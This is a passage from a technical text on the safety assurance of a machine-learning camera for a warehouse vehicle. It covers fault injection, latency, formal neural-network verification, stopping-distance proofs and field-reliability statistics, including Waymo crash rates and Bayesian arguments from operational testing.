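The formula assumes that the injections are independent and that each has the same chance of being critical. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* that the chance varies greatly between layers and bit positions. One random sample can still describe the network as a whole, but the maker can't use it to decide which layer to protect. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, only 27 of 16,625 sampled faults fell in the first layer, so the estimated share of critical faults there could be off by about 25 percentage points.

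Sampling every bit position in every layer separately would have taken 4.9 million injections. Ruospo and colleagues reduced this to 207,837 by using the weights to estimate which bit flips were likely to matter. They checked the result by injecting all 17.2 million possible faults, which took 37 days. Bires and colleagues also grouped numbers by value, because the same flip can be harmless or severely damaging depending on the number's value. For activation faults in one small network, their method needed 34,934 injections and took 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and over seven hours for an earlier method.

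These savings do not make a fault-injection campaign more realistic. Bires and colleagues acknowledge that real faults may affect several bits or occur in related places and times, and that their method does not address this.

### From a share of faults to a failure rate

A fault-injection campaign estimates what happens once a fault has occurred. To get a failure rate, the maker also needs to know how often faults occur, which has to come from radiation tests, the chip's supplier or records of use. If upsets (spontaneous bit flips) occur once in 100,000 hours and 2% of them are critical, the critical failure rate is 0.00001 × 0.02 = 0.0000002 per hour, or one in 5 million hours.

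The multiplication is valid only under several assumptions. The upset rate must refer to the same memory that the campaign covered, in an environment like the warehouse. Real upsets must flip one bit at a time and be spread across bits in the same proportions as the injected ones. The images in the campaign must resemble those in use, because a flip that is harmless in good light may be critical in poor light. The 2% must come from the final 8-bit program. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) reports that electromagnetic faults in stored weights significantly degraded floating-point networks, while integer versions were more resistant, so a percentage measured on the 32-bit original could be badly wrong.

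The product is also a rate of upsets, not of missed people. A flipped weight stays flipped until the camera reloads its weights, so one upset can spoil many encounters. Suppose the vehicle works 20 hours a day and has 10 encounters an hour, and the camera reloads its weights daily. Even if a critical upset blinded the camera until the next reload, it would spoil at most 200 encounters. That adds at most 4 misses per 100,000 hours. The maker's claim allows almost 1,000 misses in that time, so upsets would use up at most about 0.4% of the allowance. With a reload every 30 days, the share could reach 12%. On these invented figures, half-hidden people are a bigger risk to the maker's claim than flipped bits, provided that the camera reloads its weights often.

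Corrupted state can persist in real hardware. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) exposed a small board to a proton beam while it repeatedly classified the same ten images. The workload stopped seven times, and twice it kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer of these two events, the board answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the images showed a bird. The answers arrived at the normal pace, and the system log, a memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The errors might have continued for longer, but a scheduled reload ended the observation.

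At 30 frames per second, 39 bad frames would blind the warehouse camera for 1.3 seconds. A watchdog timer, which restarts a program that stops responding, would not have helped because the program was still responding. Memon and colleagues conclude that such systems need to check the content of their answers. For example, the camera could regularly run its network on a stored picture of a person and stop the vehicle if the network fails to detect the person.

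### How the fault model shapes the result

In *RAPID-DNN*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026) used injected hardware faults to decide which layers of a neural network to run on each of two different accelerators, chips specialised for neural networks. An existing method assigns layers to chips for speed and low energy use, and they also aimed to limit the accuracy lost to faults. They simulated bit flips in the weights and activations of five image classifiers, using 512 images and averaging over 50 trials.

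With 10% of the numbers corrupted, average accuracy was 47.49% under the existing method and 57.30% under the new assignment, compared with about 80% without faults. The new assignment took an estimated 2.38% more time and 3.34% more energy.

A 10% fault rate is extreme, and Debnath and colleagues list it as a stress test. In the warehouse camera it would mean 200,000 corrupted weights at once. With 1% of the numbers corrupted, the new assignment gained only 0.48 to 1.26 percentage points. It is also unclear why moving a layer to the other chip protects it, since the simulation injects faults in the same way on both. The experiments used no physical chip, so the figures are evidence only about a simulation. The differences between layers are probably more useful to a maker who can protect only part of a network. In AlexNet, an older classifier, faults in the second layer alone lowered accuracy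 by an average of 57.85 percentage points at a 1% fault rate.

Flips in the lowest bits barely affected accuracy in this simulation, which stayed at 80.38% on average even with 10% of the numbers corrupted. But Guimarães and colleagues found that low-order bits caused most of the silent errors on their board, while flips in the sign bit of an 8-bit weight rarely caused silent errors and tended to crash the program.

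Both results can be right. Debnath and colleagues used 16-bit numbers, where flipping one of the lowest four bits changes the value by at most 8 steps in 65,536, or about 0.01% of its range. In an 8-bit number, the same flip can change the value by 8 steps in 256, or about 3%. The flips on the board also accumulated, and any changed classification counted as an error. Average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, as it did when Rane converted networks to 8 bits.

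The results therefore depend heavily on which bits are flipped. *AFarePart* (2025), another method for dividing networks between edge accelerators, injects flips only in the lowest bits of quantised weights, on the grounds that such flips are more common in low-power devices. A network could look robust under that fault model and fail badly when a higher bit flips. The maker needs some evidence of which faults occur in its own device's memory before it can use either result.

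### Late answers

At 2 metres per second, the vehicle moves 20 centimetres closer to the person for every 100 milliseconds of delay. A correct detection that comes too late for the brakes is a miss under the maker's definition. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) also lists delayed responses, alongside faults and incorrect decisions, as possible causes of catastrophe in autonomous vehicles.

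Developers often report average latency, which is weak evidence because an average can hide a few late answers among many quick ones. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) shows how large the gap between average and late answers can be. Swami ran an image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a newer relative of the Jetson Nano, while other programs competed for the machine. One version of the classifier ran on the graphics processor and the other on the general-purpose processor, which also ran the competing programs. Each version was allowed 100 milliseconds per image, and each condition covered ten trials of 500 images.

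The version on the graphics processor averaged 10.6 milliseconds and stayed below 11 under the combined load. The table gives the results for the general-purpose processor. The 99th percentile is the time that one answer in 100 exceeded.

| Competing load | Average latency | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| Processor 25% busy | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| Processor 50% busy | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
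| Processor 75% busy | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| Processor 100% busy | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |
| Processor, memory, disk and radio together | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

At 25% load, the average response time was a third of the time limit, yet more than one answer in 100 was late. Accuracy tests would have missed these delays because the load changed the outputs little or not at all. Outputs on the general-purpose processor were identical to those from the unloaded run, and no class probability on the graphics processor moved by more than 0.025.

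The experiment provides less clear evidence of why the graphics processor did so well. The two versions used different software and number formats, and Swami timed the whole process on one but only the network on the other. Swami accepts that isolation from the competing programs can't fully explain the result. The machine was also not a medical device, and the 100-millisecond budget was only a representative figure.

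Swami proposes that a device should pass only if its outputs stay stable and its 99th-percentile latency is within the budget. This is a much better test than average latency, but at ten images per second it still permits a late answer every ten seconds. One late frame may not matter for the warehouse camera if the next is on time. But the processor can stay busy for seconds and make many frames late in a row, so here too the maker should count encounters.

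### Measured maximum and worst-case execution time

The maker could also record the longest time observed. Suppose the slowest of a million runs under many loads takes 62 milliseconds. The true maximum is at least 62, and it may be higher, because the slowest combination of input, memory contents and competing programs may never have come up. The maker also can't rely on testing only at the heaviest load, because in Swami's table answers were, if anything, slightly slower at 75% load than at 100%.

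Worst-case execution time is the longest that a program can take on given hardware, over all inputs and starting states. Engineers can rarely calculate it exactly, but they can sometimes prove an upper bound without running the program. They trace the possible paths through the code, find the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, use a model of the processor to bound the time for each stretch of code, and add up the bounds along the slowest path.

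If this gives the maker a bound of 95 milliseconds, the true worst case lies between 62 and 95. With a deadline of 100, the proof shows that every answer will arrive on time, as long as the model of the processor is right. With a deadline of 80, the maker can't tell whether an answer could be late, because the longest measured time is below the deadline and the proven bound is above it.

The loops in a typical image network repeat a fixed number of times, which makes them easy to account for when proving an upper bound on the network's running time. The processor's timing is harder to account for. On a chip where several cores and a graphics processor share one memory, the time for a single memory access depends on what the rest of the chip is doing, and the vendor may not publish the details. A bound that assumes the slowest possible time for every access may be too high to use. A simple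 microcontroller that runs one program is a much better candidate for such a proof.

Even a good bound covers only the program's own running time. The deadline also has to leave time for the camera to capture the image, for other tasks that run first and for the stop signal to reach the brakes.

When no useful bound exists, the maker can add an independent timer that stops the vehicle whenever an answer is late. This prevents a late answer from causing a collision, but it also causes unnecessary stops. Pasandideh and colleagues cite an experiment by Pourreza and Narasimhan on small edge computers, in which tight time limits produced up to 30% false alarms in fault-free runs, too many for a vehicle to stay in service for long.

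### Other faults and actual harm

A fault-injection campaign gives no information about faults outside its fault model. Flipping bits in the weights does not reproduce a failing power supply, a disturbed clock or a damaged cable. In the proton experiment, all nine failures began while a wide beam covered the processor, the memory chip and surrounding circuits, and none began under a narrower beam centred on the processor. Memon and colleagues warn that the wide beam was also used later, after the board had absorbed more radiation, so they can't say which part was at fault. A campaign that injected faults only in the processor might have missed all nine failures.

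Darvishi (2026) notes in *From Sensors to Silicon* that a drop in a network's confidence may come from a noisy sensor, corrupted hardware, heat or competition for the processor, and that several of these can occur at once. A hot afternoon in the warehouse could both slow the processor and add noise to the image. Injecting one fault at a time would not reveal a miss that occurs only when both happen.

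A wrong output also does not necessarily lead to harm. In the Jetson Nano study, the robot followed its line by simpler means and stopped for obstacles with an ultrasonic sensor, so its path stayed the same however many objects the detector lost. The warehouse camera does trigger the brakes, so the maker can replay whole encounters with injected faults and check whether the camera still sends the stop signal in time. A bench test of the camera cannot show whether a missing signal would injure anyone, because that also depends on the vehicle's other safeguards and the person's chance to step aside.

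## Evidence from mathematical proof

Unlike a test, a proof can show how a network behaves on inputs that nobody will ever try. Suppose the maker of the warehouse camera takes a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels and lets every pixel vary by up to two brightness levels up or down. Each pixel then has up to five possible values, so there are up to 5⁴⁰⁹⁶ images, a number with 2,863 digits. Nobody could test them all, but a proof can sometimes cover them all in seconds.

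Engineers call this formal verification. For a neural network, the statement to prove is usually that every input in a stated region produces an output in a stated set. Here the region is the altered images, and the set is all scores above the detection threshold of 0.5.

### Bounding the output of a small network

The simplest method, interval propagation, takes only basic arithmetic. Consider an invented network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, two hidden neurons and one output:

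*h*₁ = ReLU(2*a* − *b*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b*)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and *c* is a constant. Suppose the developer wants to prove that *y* is positive whenever *a* is between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3.

1. The value of 2*a* − *b* is at least 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and at most 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. ReLU changes nothing here, so *h*₁ lies in [0.7, 1.3].
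2. The value of *a* + *b* lies between 0.6 and 1.0, so *h*₂ lies in [0.6, 1.0].
3. The difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ is therefore at least 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3 and at most 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7.

If *c* is 0.5, *y* lies in [0.2, 1.2], which proves that *y* is positive for all of the infinitely many input pairs. If *c* is 0.2, the method gives [−0.1, 0.9], which includes negative numbers, so it does not prove that *y* is positive.

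*y* is also always positive with *c* = 0.2. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged in this region, so *y* = (2*a* − *b*) − (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* − 2*b* + *c*, and its true minimum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. Interval propagation gives a lower figure because it bounds *h*₁ and *h*₂ separately. The lowest *h*₁ requires *a* = 0.5 and the highest *h*₂ requires *a* = 0.7, but *a* can't have both values at once.

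One remedy is to split the region and repeat the calculation on each piece. With *c* = 0.2, three pieces are enough:

| Range of *a* | Lowest *h*₁ | Highest *h*₂ | Lower bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Another remedy is to track how each quantity depends on the inputs. The developer writes *a* as 0.6 + 0.1*e*₁ and *b* as 0.2 + 0.1*e*₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. The output is then 0.4 + 0.1*e*₁ − 0.2*e*₂, which can't fall below 0.1. Researchers call a set written this way a zonotope.

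### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if the property holds whenever the method reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval propagation is sound but not complete. With *c* = 0.05 the property is false, and a complete method would eventually find a counterexample such as *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, where *y* is −0.05. Interval propagation would only give another interval that includes zero, so the developer couldn't tell this case from the one with *c* = 0.2.

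Soundness matters more than completeness for assurance, because an unsound method may approve a dangerous network, while an incomplete one may leave the maker without an answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes both sound and unsound tools. PyRAT's bounds always contain every possible output, and for ReLU networks it reaches an answer given enough time. SobolBox samples inputs to search for the extremes of the output, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

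Complete verification can take a lot of computing time. If a neuron's input can be either negative or positive, its ReLU has two cases, so 20 such neurons have about a million combinations. Most leading tools calculate bounds first and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose, a strategy known as branch and bound. This avoids most of the combinations, but a hard problem can still exceed any practical time limit.

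### What verification tools can handle

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, gives each tool a series of tasks, each with a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025 the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 tasks in the main track. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 tasks with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The two years aren't directly comparable, because the main track grew from 16 sets of tasks to 24.

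The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, so the warehouse camera's network, with 2 million weights, is well within that range. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. Some tasks for the largest network changed only one pixel, while others changed all 150,528 input values. The table shows the best tool's results on four sets of tasks. A task counts as solved if the tool found either a proof or a counterexample.

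| Networks | Property | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs | The advice to the pilot obeys stated rules over ranges of aircraft states | 186 of 186 |
| Eight networks that generate a road image and estimate the distance to a vehicle in it | The estimate stays close to the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
| Two classifiers of small images, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 160 of 200 |
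| Six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 38 of 60 |

The organisers of the last two sets favoured hard tasks, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary images. Tests of the six classifiers on complete datasets are a better guide. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, one classifier got 83.5% of images right. For 66.0% of images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network would still give the right answer if every pixel value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 levels got 57.2% right, with proofs for 35.5%.

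Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these images correctly, so training for easier proofs can greatly reduce accuracy. The maker could prove more about its camera, but the camera could also miss more people.

Verification tools also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They counted one such answer from the winner and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck. Vibecheck solved 3,108 tasks, and its developers had created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. But a count of zero doesn't show that a tool is sound. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

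The maker could therefore run two unrelated tools and investigate any disagreement. It would be even better if the tool wrote out its proof in a form that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. The tools are becoming easier to run. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to use the winning tool from MATLAB, a common engineering program.

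### Why the quantised network needs its own proof

The calculations on the small network assumed exact arithmetic. Suppose rounding on the device can shift *y* by up to 0.15. With *c* = 0.2, the true minimum of 0.1 could become −0.05. The proof that *y* is positive would still be correct for exact arithmetic, but it wouldn't cover the rounded calculations that the device performs.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) says that various verification tools assume exact arithmetic, which is unrealistic for real computers. Rounding can matter even without quantisation. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Rounding to 8 bits is much coarser, and Rane's measurements showed that it can change a network's decisions.

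To deal with this, the maker can prove the property directly for the 8-bit network, with every rounding step included. Alternatively, the maker can prove, not just measure, a limit on how much the two networks' outputs can differ, and subtract it from the margin in the original proof. With *c* = 0.5, interval propagation showed that *y* is at least 0.2, so a limit of 0.15 on the rounding error still leaves a margin of 0.05.

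Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, take the second approach. They calculate a zonotope for the output of each network and subtract one from the other. Rounding to the nearest integer changes a number by at most 0.5, so their analysis can replace a rounded number with the original plus an unknown amount between −0.5 and 0.5. They use a looser approximation where a number may also exceed the range that the chosen number of bits can store.

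They tried this on ten of the aircraft networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits. When each input could vary by about 0.012 in either direction, their more precise version took about a tenth of a second and bounded the error to an interval 1.4 wide on average. When the inputs could vary by 0.102, the interval was 705.6 wide. An older method gave intervals 8.5 and 435.0 wide, respectively. Widening the input range less than ninefold therefore made the more precise version's interval about 500 times as wide. The bound is useful only if it is small compared with the gap between the network's two highest scores.

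Approximations in the analysis probably cause more of that width than rounding does. At the second-largest region, the newer method's bounds differed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the 10-bit network rounds sixteen times more finely. Better analysis might therefore narrow the bounds without any change to the network.

Every experiment also used regions around the same input point, and each network had only about 13,000 parameters. The camera's network has roughly 150 times as many. Debbas and colleagues say that verification of quantised networks is still limited, and that exact methods require a lot of computation and scale poorly. The 2026 competition included traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are almost all either +1 or −1, the most extreme form of quantisation, but the tasks covered only three images per network.

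The maker might settle for a weaker guarantee. *SimCert* (2026) proposes a probabilistic certificate that a compressed network behaves like the original. Such a certificate allows some chance of error, so it is closer to statistical evidence from tests than to a proof.

### Why nobody can prove that the camera misses no one

None of these tasks involves proving that a network detects every person. Stating that property formally would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a person, and nobody has one. Anyone who did could program the definition directly as the detector and would not need a neural network.

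Researchers therefore usually start from an image with a known label and prove that small changes to it don't matter. One set of tasks in VNN-COMP applies this approach to a simplified object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property holds if, after any permitted change, at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. This is fairly close to "the camera still detects this person", but it covers only images that are almost identical to the first, which excludes a photograph of the same person in a different coat.

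Physical changes are also hard to cover. Another set of tasks involves checking whether a label stays the same when a camera on an indoor robot moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. If a forklift knocks the warehouse camera 2.5 degrees out of line, the camera turns 10,000 times as much as in those tasks.

The road-image networks in the table show another way to write a specification. A generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a road with a vehicle at that distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools need to consider only those five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The tools proved the property in 8 of the 21 tasks and found counterexamples in 12. A similar generator could draw people in a warehouse, but the proof would cover only the pictures the generator can draw. The maker would need other evidence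 that those pictures include what the camera will see.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The international standard on such proofs is ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Its 2022 draft distinguishes local properties, which concern inputs close to one sample input, from global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to write when each input has a meaning. For example, an engineer can state the valid range of an aircraft's speed, but there is no comparable rule for the brightness of a single pixel in an image.

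The draft says that statistics can demonstrate robustness but that proving it takes some form of formal analysis. It has two main requirements for such an analysis:

- To prove that a network keeps performing well on noisy inputs, the developer has to state a stability property, which says how far the output stays the same as the inputs vary. The criterion for judging it has to specify the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. It has to hold over the whole range, not just for a set of examples.
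- To prove that the output stays within bounds, the developer has to use sensitivity analysis, which examines how much the output varies and which inputs cause the variation.

For the warehouse camera, a stability criterion might require that the score for the person stay above 0.5 if any pixel in a given image changes by up to two levels. The maker has to choose the two-level limit and the number of images to cover. A proof for 5,000 images does not guarantee the same result for image 5,001. The share of images with a proof is a statistic that depends on how the maker sampled them.

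### Proofs about the rest of the vehicle

The maker can prove more useful things about the parts of the system that engineers designed by hand. One example is the stopping distance. Suppose the vehicle travels at *v* metres per second, brakes *T* seconds after the camera captures the image, and slows by *k* metres per second every second. It then travels

*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*k*)

before it stops. With *v* = 2, *T* = 0.2 and *k* = 2, this is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres. The distance increases with speed and delay and decreases with stronger braking. The formula therefore proves that 1.4 metres is enough for every speed up to 2, every delay up to 0.2 and every braking rate of at least 2.

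A person may also be walking towards the vehicle. At 1.5 metres per second, they cover 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds that the vehicle takes to stop. The camera therefore has to detect them in an image taken when they are at least 3.2 metres away.

The result depends on the assumptions about the vehicle. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, the necessary distance rises from 3.2 to 5.7 metres. The maker has to measure the brakes on the worst floor and with the heaviest load that the operating conditions allow. The delay also needs a proven upper limit that includes the program's worst-case execution time.

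A simple monitor is another good candidate for proof. Suppose a small program checks every 10 milliseconds whether a valid answer has arrived from the network, and applies the brakes after ten checks in a row without one. It needs to store only the number of checks since the last valid answer (0 to 10), whether that answer was "clear", and whether the brakes are on. That makes at most 11 × 2 × 2 = 44 states. A model checker, a tool that explores every state a program can reach, can confirm that the brakes always come on after the tenth check without a valid answer.

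Like a watchdog timer, this monitor can't catch a wrong answer that arrives on time. The maker still needs tests to show that the network detects people. The proofs show that the network has to detect each person by the time they are 3.2 metres away, and the maker can check this in every staged encounter.

### Explanations from inside the network

Mechanistic evidence, which explains a network's behaviour from its inner workings, is related to proof but weaker. In the small network, the formula *y* = *a* − 2*b* + *c* provides both. It explains exactly how the output depends on the inputs in that region, and it proves the minimum.

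Nobody can write a simple formula for how a network with 2 million weights responds to every image in a warehouse, so researchers look for partial explanations. For example, the maker could find the neurons that become active when an image contains a person, then change the colour of the person's vest in the image and check whether those neurons stay active. The maker could also switch those neurons off and check whether the detection score falls.

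If the neurons respond mainly to yellow vests, the maker should stage more encounters with people in other clothes. If they respond to the shape of a body, the maker has some reason to expect the test results to carry over to unfamiliar clothing. That is useful when the maker can't test every kind of clothing, but the explanation comes from a limited set of images. Other neurons may determine the camera's output on images outside that set, so the explanation can't provide an upper limit on the camera's miss rate.

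## Evidence from operation, development process and expert judgement

Field data, the records of how a system behaved in real use, leave less doubt about realism than test results do. A vehicle working in a real warehouse operates among people, lighting and floors that its maker could only imitate in tests. But the data start to accumulate only once people are already sharing the aisles with the vehicle.

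### Failure-free hours in a fleet

Suppose the maker has sold 500 vehicles that each drive 8 hours a day, and wants to claim that a vehicle hits a person less than once in a million hours. By the same reasoning as for staged encounters, the maker needs about 3 million hours (ln 20/0.000001) without a collision to claim this with 95% confidence. The fleet drives 4,000 hours a day, so this takes 749 days.

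The maker will probably want to improve the software during those two years. If it releases an update every 90 days and treats each version as a new system, the count restarts every 360,000 hours, and the data support only a rate of about 8 in a million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes this strict view: test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them.

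Adding up hours from different vehicles also makes sense only if the vehicles and warehouses are alike. If 450 of the 500 vehicles work in one customer's new, bright buildings, the total is weak evidence about an old, dim one. However large the fleet is, 749 days of driving can't show how the brakes or image sensors will behave in their sixth year.

The collision claim is much stricter than the camera claim. At 10 encounters an hour, a million hours contain 10 million encounters, and a camera that misses 1 person in 1,000 would miss 10,000 of them. The vehicle's other safeguards and people's own reactions would have to prevent a collision in almost all of those cases.

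### The limits for very low failure rates

For a rate of one in a billion hours, the same fleet would need about 2,050 years. In 1993, Butler and Finelli made this point for aircraft computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using a requirement of at most one failure in a billion 10-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 computers on test at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

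Testing can still take impractically long when engineers find and fix faults, then extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an experimental program whose failure probability had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as its developers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

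Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging slows down like this. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the software less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Only a long run without failures can restore confidence, which is the best reason for the maker to restart its count after an update.

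Littlewood and Strigini consider such strict requirements meaningful because, even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They conclude that combining several kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not failure rates this low for complex software.

Fatal car crashes are more common than that, but still rare. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher.

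### Results from driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The rates below cover crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
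|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, the reduction is 95%, with about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The results for individual cities are less certain. Atlanta had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, but the upper bound on its rate is about 0.35 per million miles (3 divided by 8.6 million), which is above the human rate of 0.22. Atlanta's record alone doesn't show that the taxis cause fewer serious injuries there.

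The comparison also depends on the benchmark. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its taxis drive, but not for the time of day. The benchmark leaves out freeways and includes every kind of human driver, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive ones. But police records miss some human crashes, and Waymo doesn't correct for this in the serious-injury figures, which probably understates its advantage. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also raised the limitation that the taxis drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

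Waymo has a commercial interest in the result, so outside analysis is useful. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 95%, but the two figures measure different things, because the study's crash rates are far too high to count only serious injuries. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

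Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't meet their test. The test requires those miles to be driven without a death, by a car that doesn't change. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries and cover years of changing software. Waymo treats the results as a check after the fact, and uses other evidence to decide whether each release is safe enough. The maker of the warehouse vehicle also needs other evidence, because it has to decide whether to sell the first vehicle before the fleet has driven an hour.

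### Needing fewer hours because of earlier evidence

A Bayesian calculation includes what engineers knew before the first mile, which Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out. The assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the field data. Unlike the classical 95% confidence level, the result is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit.

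However, nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate, and when the data contain few failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets an engineering goal. The method then uses the prior that gives the lowest final confidence among all those that fit this statement.

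Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and *p* the limit that the maker wants to claim, which has to be higher than ε. If there are no failures, the worst prior allows only two rates. It gives probability θ to ε itself, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ goes to a rate just above *p*, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean record. After *n* hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is

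*C* = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting *C* to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives approximately

*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (*p* − ε)

For the warehouse fleet, *p* is 1 in a million. Suppose the engineering goal is ten times stricter, at 1 in 10 million.

| Prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | Failure-free hours needed | Days for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.71 million | 1,429 |
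| 50% | 3.27 million | 818 |
| 70% | 2.33 million | 583 |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 208 |

An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs 208 days instead of 749, but one who is 50% confident needs more than 749. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. If the goal is for a car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that it meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

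At 95% prior confidence, the formula gives zero hours, because the assessor already has the confidence the claim requires. The maker therefore has to defend the prior as carefully as the field data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The 44-state braking monitor is an example, though it covers only missing answers.

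The method also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that a failure in one hour doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next, and that the log contains every failure. It can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, no matter how long the system runs without failing. After a failure, it can require much more evidence than a less conservative prior would. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, supporting a particular claim after a single death takes 3.88 billion miles with the conservative method, compared with 1.15 billion with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely.

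### Keeping some credit after a change

Resetting the count every 90 days makes the target harder to meet, even with a good prior. At 90% prior confidence, 360,000 clean hours support a rate of about 2.2 in a million, still short of the target. Counting the hours from before each reset as at least partial evidence would help.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the miles a car has already driven count as evidence when it moves to a new city or gets new software. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the claim about the old version. If an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% certainty it needs about 170 million more.

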